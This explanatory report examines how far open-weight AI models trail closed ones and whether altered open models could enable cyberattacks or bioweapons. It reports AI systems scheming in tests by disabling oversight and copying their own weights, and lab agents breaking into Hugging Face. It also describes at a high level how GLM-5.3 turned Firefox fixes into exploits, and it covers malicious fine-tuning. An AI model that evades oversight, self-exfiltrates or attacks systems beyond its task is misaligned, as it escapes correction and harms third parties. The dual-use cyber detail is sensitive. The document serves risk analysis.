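The other test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

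These results imply quite different lags:

- If finishing the range once is enough, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. Aesop Academy (2026) reported on 4 May that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had both finished it within a single month. Raschka's general index gives a similar lag of 95 days.
- If the standard is average progress through the range, the lag was under eight months, because Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had performed like the eight-month-old Claude Opus 4.5. The published figures don't pin it down more closely.
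- If the standard is finishing most attempts, or achieving code execution in V8, there was no lag to report in July. No open model had matched the closed ones, so the clock was still running.

One success in ten is also weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45% could plausibly produce it. The range is also easier than a real company network, since it has no defenders and its designers deliberately left a way through. The institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

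The zero on code execution in July may not have lasted long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, another open model, on 14 August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it is good at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced that ability in Claude Mythos Preview about five months before their article, though they don't claim that the two models are equally good. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's list includes an independent study from October in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for the Firefox browser, so their basic claim seems sound.

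### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with hacking, so those outputs would contain plenty of general knowledge and ordinary programming but few exploits. A model trained on them could come close to Fable on standard benchmarks and remain much weaker at building exploits.

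If this is right, general indexes understate how far a distilled model trails in the areas that closed developers guard most carefully. But this explanation depends on an allegation that nobody has publicly proved, and several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Another possible explanation is that browser exploits are harder to learn.

The lag measured on release day doesn't limit what people can later get out of the same weights, as GLM-5.3 shows. In a passage quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai therefore improved its model's hacking ability in about two months without building a new base. Distillation may still have contributed, because post-training data can include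 another model's outputs. However, Z.ai has far more money and expertise than most makers of derivatives.

### Reasons to suspect a longer lag

Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, indexes built on public benchmarks understate the lag.

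In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate a program into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Part of the difference could be that PortBench is harder and so separates strong models better. Still, Z.ai places GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2, so the lag on that test was longer than four months.

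DeepSeek-R1 is an older example of the same pattern. When it came out in January 2025, it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that 11 months after o1-preview appeared, neither R1 nor any later open model had matched OpenAI's o1 models on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The article notes that its data are limited, but it shows that a model can catch up on a broad index without catching up on unfamiliar problems.

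Closed developers also don't release everything they have. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and other companies hold back models for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch can't score a model that has too few public results, and Raschka counts only publicly available closed models. A company may have had an ability for months before it appears in either index, so open-weight models may trail the true frontier by longer than the indexes show.

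### Reasons to suspect a shorter lag

Tests may understate what open models can do. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Lyptus found a much larger effect when it let GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. The length of hacking task the model could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

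Weak elicitation exaggerates the lag only if testers have tried less hard with open models than with closed ones, because more effort would improve the results of both. But none of these measurements includes fine-tuning on a specific task, which people can do with open weights but mostly not with closed models.

Poor hosting can also lower an open model's score. Many companies run open models for customers, and results can vary with the software they use and how much they compress the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the PortBench result. Overall, the evidence that the usual figures understate the lag looks stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate it.

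Missing data, like poor hosting, can make the gap look larger than it is. In October 2025, Epoch didn't have enough results to score some of the newest open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and it expected that including them would have made the current gap smaller.

### Chips and defences against copying

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so obstacles to their work could lengthen the lag. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the US government had tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. The article estimates that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six.

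Raschka's December figures show no such widening yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by 64 days at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. But any effect would take time to appear, because a model released in November may depend heavily on chips and data that its developer obtained months earlier. The next few Chinese releases will be a better test.

### The wait for ordinary hardware

All these lags are for the best open-weight models, which are too large for the laptops and gaming PCs where most derivatives run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips, and even then used a compressed version.

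According to an August 2025 finding on Epoch's list, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That year starts at the closed model's release, so it includes the time an open model of any size takes to catch up. If that takes four months, a model that fits on a gaming PC could take up to eight months more.

The estimate is over a year old, and the delay may have changed since. It is probably too short for the most common uncensored models, which are considerably smaller than what a good graphics card can hold. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than in practice, for the same reasons as large ones. The delay does not affect people who rent servers to run the full-size model.

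## Does trailing the frontier make these models a manageable problem?

Many AI safety researchers have found it reassuring that open models trail the frontier. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Andrew Dickson recalls asking several leading researchers, during a week at the research centre Constellation in August 2024, why nearly all the work on keeping AI under human control concerned models inside the big companies. Most were much less worried about open models because they expected trouble to appear first in the more capable closed models, giving the world time to deal with it before open models caught up.

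Scott Alexander made a similar case in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks open models pose only a limited threat of an AI takeover because well-behaved closed models would have about six months to raise the alarm and prepare.

This argument has four premises:

1. Dangers appear in closed models before they appear in open ones.
2. The developers of closed models notice the dangers and report them.
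3. Governments and companies act before open models catch up.
4. Stronger, better-controlled AI systems can defend people against weaker ones.

Stopping the release of a dangerous open model would hardly matter if stronger systems could always beat weaker ones. If they can't, much depends on how early developers notice a danger and how quickly everyone else responds.

### Do dangers appear first in closed models?

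These models nearly always trail the frontier in raw ability. Closed models led on every test in the previous section, and their lead may be largest where it matters most for loss of control. AISI found a longer lag for open models on full network attacks than on short hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models lack some of closed models' ability to generalise. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he relies on AISI's measurement.

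Harmful behaviour, however, can appear in open-weight models with little or no lag behind the frontier. In December 2024, researchers put leading models in situations that rewarded scheming, which means pursuing a goal covertly. Some models tried to disable their oversight or to copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. Dickson cites this study as evidence of trouble inside the labs, but one of the models that schemed was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published that July.

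People also try things with AI that a large company would not. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It did no serious damage. The developer didn't need open weights, because the software behind ChaosGPT was built to use OpenAI's closed models, but this meant OpenAI could have cut off the account. Dickson concludes that if a use of AI agents becomes possible, someone will attempt it, however destructive it is.

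### Would developers notice and report them?

Dickson doubts that companies would promptly tell the public about a serious loss-of-control problem. He thought Anthropic had probably made the strongest disclosure commitments of any lab, yet in early 2025 it promised only to publish summaries of its evaluations and safeguards for deployed models. The company could keep that promise while staying silent for months about alarming behaviour in a model still in development.

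Even an honest company would have to decide what was worth reporting. Researchers disagreed about whether the scheming experiments were a cause for concern, and senior politicians barely reacted. Dickson quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who doubted that even catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to stop using it.

This is a bigger problem for loss of control than for misuse. If a model builds a web browser exploit, other people can run it to confirm that it works, but they can argue for years about whether a model that misbehaves in an artificial test would do the same in real life.

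### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 tested some of this. AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability, were probably responsible. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published later, describes this finding and how the company moved to contain the agents.

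This gives some support to the view that open models are manageable. The danger appeared first in a closed lab, as predicted, and a company could identify the agents, contain them and publish a report. If an anonymous person had been running altered open weights on rented servers, investigators would have had to find that person first.

However, the warning may come late. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the attackers, and by then the victim had already gone public. OpenAI had good reason to watch those agents closely, because it was testing how well they could hack. A developer that misses an attack in progress might also miss a less obvious warning sign.

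The incident also gave supporters of open models an argument, because Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself. A security team investigating an attack may need to show an AI model malicious code, which a closed model may refuse to discuss. The team may also have to share private logs with the model, and it can keep these on its own servers if it runs the model itself. Using OpenAI's models would have meant sending the logs to the company whose agents were responsible for the attack.

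We can't tell from this evidence how often an equally capable open model would do the same, but it does show that keeping weights private is not enough to keep a model under control.

### Can the world act in time?

Even if closed developers raised the alarm, someone would still have to stop dangerous open releases or prepare for them. Dickson thinks some developers would carry on releasing open models. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, argued that open models should be much safer against unintentional harm because more people can scrutinise them. If even one developer released a dangerous model, anyone could download it. Most of the leading open developers are now Chinese, so American restraint alone would achieve little.

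American companies aren't showing much restraint either. In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. According to Alexander, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

The companies have a financial stake in their positions. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and hidden its real difficulties.

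Governments could step in, but Dickson expects them to be slow. The industry fiercely opposed California's SB-1047, though he considers the bill's provisions fairly modest. A law covering one state or country would also do little against loss of control, since companies could run their models elsewhere. Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model (Dickson's post names the wrong version) with approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could get it through a link on the forum 4chan. He believes an effective ban would need extreme surveillance and severe penalties for possession, which he does not advocate.

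When he wrote, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. He thought that was too short to negotiate a global agreement, and the recent estimates are shorter.

These are strong objections to relying on a ban, but they matter less for other defences. A software company can fix a vulnerability, and a DNA supplier can start screening its orders, without waiting for a treaty.

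### How long is long enough?

The lag protects people only if it is longer than the time it takes to get defences in place, counting from when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. If defences take longer than the lag, people are exposed for the difference.

For example, if an ability first appears in April 2026 and open models lag by four to seven months, they match it between August and November. The three-month and twelve-month durations for the defences are invented.

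| | Lag of 4 months (open models match it in August 2026) | Lag of 7 months (open models match it in November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Defences take 3 months (ready in July 2026) | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
| Defences take 12 months (ready in April 2027) | 8 months of exposure | 5 months of exposure |

Delays in noticing or reporting count towards D. If two months pass before anyone outside the company hears about the ability, the defence that takes three months to prepare is ready in September rather than July. That is too late if the lag is four months.

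D also varies a lot between defenders. A browser maker might fix a flaw within days, while a hospital with old equipment might take a year to install the fix. Publishing a fix can also help criminals, who can study it to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Models do the same in the ExploitBench tests. So the relevant D is the time until enough people are protected, which can be much longer than inventing the protection takes.

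### Abilities that people find after release

The calculation assumes that someone has to release a new open model before the ability spreads. Sometimes the necessary weights are already public.

In the comments on Dickson's post, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie agreed that there was no plan. He thought the only sensible policy was to stop releasing open models before the models became able to fully replicate and adapt on their own. Another commenter replied that this would be too late, because people can draw out a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

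The commenter's example was Llama 3.1 405B. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. Anyone could use it to fine-tune the model cheaply into a reasoning model, which had not been possible when Meta released the weights in July 2024. This ability first appeared in a public closed model two months after Meta's release, when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. A government watching closed models for warning signs would therefore have seen no reason to object to Meta's release.

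The commenter wanted policymakers to judge open models by the computing power used to train them and by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Either could give some idea of the capabilities people might later draw out of the weights. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, has expressed the same concern about "irreversible proliferation of the still-unknown latent capabilities". Segerie told the commenter that perplexity would never catch on in policy circles and that it was already too late to apply a computing limit to Llama 3. He could only hope for a wide enough gap between a model that can replicate itself and one that can take over.

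Cheap fine-tuning has limits. A commenter on another of Dickson's posts said that a $4,500 fine-tune made DeepScaleR, a small open model, competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics but left it "hilariously awful" at everything else. Z.ai got much broader gains from GLM-5.2's base when it made GLM-5.3, but it is well funded. Still, a limit on open releases would need a wide safety margin, because nobody can test a model for what future fine-tuning will add.

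### Why a constant lag is not enough

Suppose that in April 2026 closed models had become able to guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen, and that open models always stayed six months behind. Open models would reach the same level in October 2026. In 2030 they would still be six months behind, but people would have had unrestricted access to the ability for more than three years. The pathogen would be just as deadly even though much better models existed.

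Dickson makes this argument in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025), a follow-up post that criticises such scenarios for leaving out open models. One of them, *AI 2027*, is a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI companies develop superintelligence within a few years. In February 2028, a closed model in the story offers plans for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson points out that if open models lag by one year, almost anyone could get the same plans from one in February 2029. He also asks how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 while an open model with the same abilities is not worth mentioning in 2028.

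Kokotajlo replied that by then companies would be deploying large numbers of superintelligent systems throughout the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, these systems would probably detect a terrorist group before it finished its weapon. If mirror life did escape, they would have a way to stop it or at least to keep people safe. He stressed that he was not confident about any of this.

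In effect, he is saying that an ability that would be catastrophic today could be harmless in a world with much better defences. That is possible, but the safety would come from the defences, and the lag would only give people time to build them.

His reply also depends on extremely fast progress, because a six-month lead could be an enormous advantage if AI is improving explosively but a modest one if it isn't. Dickson adds that slowing the closed frontier, which many people propose for safety reasons, could make open models more dangerous. Terrorists could keep using existing models while everyone else waited longer for the systems that are supposed to stop them. If closed developers paused for as long as the lag and open developers didn't, the lead could disappear.

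### Can stronger systems defend against weaker ones?

Shlegeris, whom Dickson had quoted in support, disagreed in a comment with part of the post. His research assumes a developer that wants to control its models, because nobody else would use the techniques he studies, but that doesn't mean he expects every developer to be careful. He thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the most powerful ones, control their models. Those models could defend against attacks from uncontrolled ones, compete with them for resources, and do research faster.

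One commenter pointed out that open weights don't come with the computing power to run them at scale. A company with a better model and far more chips should have a large advantage in any contest that depends on sustained work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Another replied that this advantage shrinks when an attacker only needs instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes, since that takes very little computing power.

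Some kinds of attack may also be much easier to carry out than to stop. In the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a commenter argued that anyone relying on aligned AI to protect humanity must show that it could defend against every dangerous technology. One exception could be enough for a catastrophe. Nobody has come close to meeting this demanding standard, but an attacker would still have to find the exception and be able to exploit it.

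An uncontrolled AI might also attack while it was weaker than its opponents. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance, because it would be too late if it waited until victory was certain. A weak model would probably fail, but it could do a lot of damage first, for example by attacking power grids or financial systems.

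All this assumes the stronger systems are on our side, but Alexander himself says nobody currently knows how to align AI. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents causing the trouble belonged to one of the best-resourced closed labs.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander does not think people will prepare in time, at least for misuse. He argues that the public would much rather react to threats than prepare for them, so campaigners should save their political capital for dangers that give no warning. He counts an AI takeover among these because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready.

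He expects misuse to give plenty of warning. Criminals will use open models for hacking, companies will lose billions of dollars, and governments will panic and ban open weights. He thinks bioterrorism will probably give warning too, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two, and he expects governments to act then, long before anyone can wipe out a town.

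A ban at that point could stop the next release, but it couldn't recall the model the attackers had used. This is tolerable if abilities improve smoothly, since the models already in circulation would be only somewhat dangerous, but less so if people can later fine-tune them into something worse. The ban would also face the enforcement problems Dickson describes, although he accepts that a catastrophe might motivate countries to cooperate.

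Alexander himself raises the most serious objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between the time AI helps attackers modestly and the time it helps them enormously. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will get people's attention in any case. The second reply is better, but governments would not learn from a wave of hacking how close open models were to helping with a pathogen.

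### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Many supporters of open release would rather judge each model by its marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
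3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research and found too little evidence to establish how much open models added to the risk from many threats, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

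The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024) also used marginal risk in its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, comparing open-weight models with closed models and with other technologies. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks.

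The framework is useful because it stops people from blaming a model for information that any library could provide. But its results go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities. That judgment was reasonable in early 2024, but it can't be assumed to hold for GLM-5.3, which built working exploits for Firefox in 2026.

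The baseline also rises with every release, as Bengio and colleagues warned. If each of ten successive open models makes a successful attack 5% more likely than the one before did, none looks alarming next to its predecessor, but together they raise the likelihood by 63%. Two competing developers can even point to each other's models at the same time, each saying that its own adds almost nothing.

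A developer deciding on one release is still right to compare the new model with existing ones, because withholding it would not undo earlier releases. But a government deciding whether releases should continue at all needs a fixed baseline, such as the risk before capable open models existed. Otherwise it could approve each release in turn and reach a level of risk that it would never have accepted all at once.

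### Open models and concentrated power

The strongest reason to accept some of this risk is political. Alexander argues that people can truly own an AI model only if its weights are open. People who rely on a closed model can use it only as its owner permits, which could make them "corporate serfs" in an economy that runs on AI. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models spread the power to decide how AI should behave, and that they make independent research easier.

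The lag also weakens the argument that open models can restrain a company or government that abuses its lead in AI. If trailing by six months makes open models harmless, it may also make them useless for this purpose. Anyone who claims that open models are too weak to threaten the world but strong enough to restrain the most powerful AI companies has to explain how both can be true.

People don't need the best model to be reasonably independent. A newspaper, university or small country that runs a slightly outdated model on its own computers can keep working if an AI company raises its prices or cuts off its access. That independence is a benefit, but it would not protect anyone from a government with superintelligent weapons.

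Some people, including the programmer who writes as antirez, think the danger of permanent domination is exaggerated. He argues that one place has often gained a technological lead, and that as far as he knows no country has ever tried to make such a lead permanent. This is a generous view of history, and earlier technologies could not do their own research. But if he is right, the political case for open weights is weaker than it looks.

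Some of the proposed defences could give a few companies or governments the kind of control that supporters of open models fear. Kokotajlo's answer to terrorism that uses open models involves superintelligent systems with access to the data of American intelligence agencies and unprecedented powers of surveillance. Strictly enforcing a ban on possessing open weights would also require closely monitoring what people do on their computers. Faster software patching and better screening of DNA orders would not concentrate power in this way, so people on both sides have good reason to want them.

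## Could an altered open model help someone cause mass harm?

Faster patching and better screening of DNA orders matter most if altered open models can help someone cripple a power grid or make a pathogen. The evidence that they can is much stronger for hacking than for biology. An open model has built working attacks on current versions of Firefox, while the largest laboratory trial in biology found that AI gave novices little help. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and open models have improved a lot since.

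Neither result directly measures catastrophic risk. A model that does well in a test may add little to what attackers could already do, and even an attacker who gains a lot from a model may still be far from being able to kill thousands of people.

### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can study a security fix for clues to the flaw before Mozilla, the browser's developer, delivers the fix to users. An attacker who works quickly enough can exploit this delay, known as the patch gap.

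Epoch AI's October 2026 study, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a malicious web page.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes the design in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The researchers gave the model the version to attack and access to the code changes that Mozilla had published since. The model itself identified which changes were security fixes, chose flaws it could use and combined them into an attack that read a file from the victim's computer. It succeeded on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time.

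Besides the published fixes, GLM-5.3 used a vulnerability that nobody had published, which it rediscovered for every release. This let it escape Firefox's sandbox, an isolated process that runs web pages and is supposed to contain any damage. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. The six successes seem to share this one escape route, so they are weaker evidence about future versions than six independent successes would be. But a model that can find one such vulnerability unaided may well find another.

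The same approach failed against Chrome, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on it. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* also cautions that the experiment took place in a specially prepared environment, so not just anyone could repeat it. The $1,000 covers computing but not the expertise needed to build that environment. But an attacker would have to build it only once and could then share it.

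Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support Epoch's finding. On the ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic also made an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which refused less and could still do most normal tasks.

In another test, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. Epoch had spent almost 5,000 times as much on Chrome without success. The results probably differ because Anthropic told the model which flaws to use, while Epoch's model had to find flaws in a current version of Chrome, a much harder target than old software with well-known flaws.

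### Less time to patch

Defenders used to have weeks to install a security fix before attackers exploited the flaw, because working backwards from a fix to an attack required expertise that few people had. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

AI has removed much of that delay. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first proof that a Windows flaw was exploitable. It then built eight full exploits from 21 Windows patches, the slowest in 5.7 hours, and eight from 18 Firefox patches. Some real attackers are already about as fast. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, says attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours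 after it became public. Attackers exploited a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. Neither case is evidence that anyone used an open model.

Most organisations can't update that quickly. IT teams often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime. A company that takes a month to install updates is relying on attackers taking at least a month to exploit the flaws those updates fix.

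A cheap open model makes this problem worse by letting more people exploit the gap. Skilled government hackers could always study patches, but with an altered GLM-5.3 on rented servers, a criminal gang could do it too and could easily afford the $1,000. Firefox released six versions in about 40 days, so keeping a new exploit ready for each one would have cost an attacker only about $1,000 a week.

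Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla thinks defenders can now win decisively, because AI makes it easy to find flaws that attackers would once have spent months looking for. This is plausible for a browser that has a full-time security team and updates itself, but much less so for hospital equipment whose manufacturer no longer supports it.

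More fixes also give attackers more clues to study during the patch gap. Epoch advises developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together.

### From a stolen file to a catastrophe

An exploit that reads files from the computers of people who visit a web page could be very useful to thieves and spies, but it is only one part of an attack campaign. Anthropic notes that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

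Tests on simulated networks cover more of these steps, though they leave out defenders. Kimi K3 completed one such attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone told it to and gave it initial access. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might not need an altered version.

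A catastrophic cyberattack would probably have to disable many essential systems at once, such as power or water, and keep them down long enough for people to die. The attackers would need to understand the industrial equipment and prevent operators from switching to manual control or restoring backups. Neither the Firefox study nor ExploitBench tests any of this.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 gives some idea of the gap between a major cyberattack and a catastrophe. WannaCry was ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself, 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. It disrupted organisations around the world, including British hospitals, but did not cause mass casualties. Cheap exploits could make attacks on that scale more common, and someone might aim one at more dangerous targets. So far, though, the evidence points to more frequent and costlier cybercrime,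 and it is still speculative that this would lead to catastrophe.

### The worst that OpenAI could make of gpt-oss

In biology, a model's refusals are a poor guide to what an altered copy could do. OpenAI therefore trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

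The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Then they trained it on biology questions and taught it to search the web for answers. They also had it practise finding errors in laboratory protocols, because it trailed human experts most at this task.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was slightly better than the closed model o3 on one and worse on the others. It trailed experts at debugging protocols. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss generally did better than other open models, but by small margins.

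The same treatment did little to improve hacking ability. All the models, including o3, failed every simulated network attack unless they received hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which training on hacking didn't fix.

These results are only a rough upper bound. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and their tools fairly simple, and that restoring the biological data OpenAI had filtered out of the original training might have helped. But they probably overstated what gpt-oss added over rival open models, because they did not give those models any harmful training.

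The bigger limitation is that the estimate applies to one model from 2025. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks but didn't present comparable evaluations. Kimi K3's success, though on a different simulated network, shows that the hacking results were out of date a year later.

Biological knowledge has probably spread too. An independent 2026 safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, found that its capabilities were close to those of closed models and that it refused fewer dangerous requests. For altered models, the finding about capabilities matters more. But the evaluation tested only the model, so it can't show whether a person using it would succeed in a laboratory.

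Some developers do publish safety assessments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open-weight model as "Limited" for biological weapons. This means the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders, or add materially to the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Such comparisons have the moving-baseline problem, which is why Wallace and colleagues urged developers in 2025 to consider absolute risk as well.

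### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether chatbots help people do biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

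The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus of a kind that researchers use to deliver genes. Nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more.

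| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture alone, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI may still have helped a little. People who had it were more successful at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. They also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

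So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of completing the core tasks.

The models' impressive test scores may not have carried over to hands-on work because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Anyone who judged the danger from that study alone would probably overestimate it.

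### Does the trial still apply?

The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers off, which made them a reasonable stand-in for altered open models. If open models trail closed ones by two to seven months, they reached the general level of the trial's models by about early 2026. The trial is therefore a fair guide to what a novice could have done then with an uncensored version of the best open model.

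The trial is a poorer guide to late 2026. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised biology models make far fewer errors in sequence analysis and protocols, and wrong sequences were one of the main obstacles in the trial. People are also getting better at using AI. The difficulty of learning laboratory technique from text has probably changed less. Only a new trial could show how much these changes matter together, and Hong and colleagues say that theirs should not be used as an estimate of the worst case.

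The trial also did not test trained biologists, who are the users in one of the more worrying scenarios. A trained biologist can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question, so the same model may help an expert much more than a beginner. Far fewer experts than amateurs want to kill large numbers of people, but one expert might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

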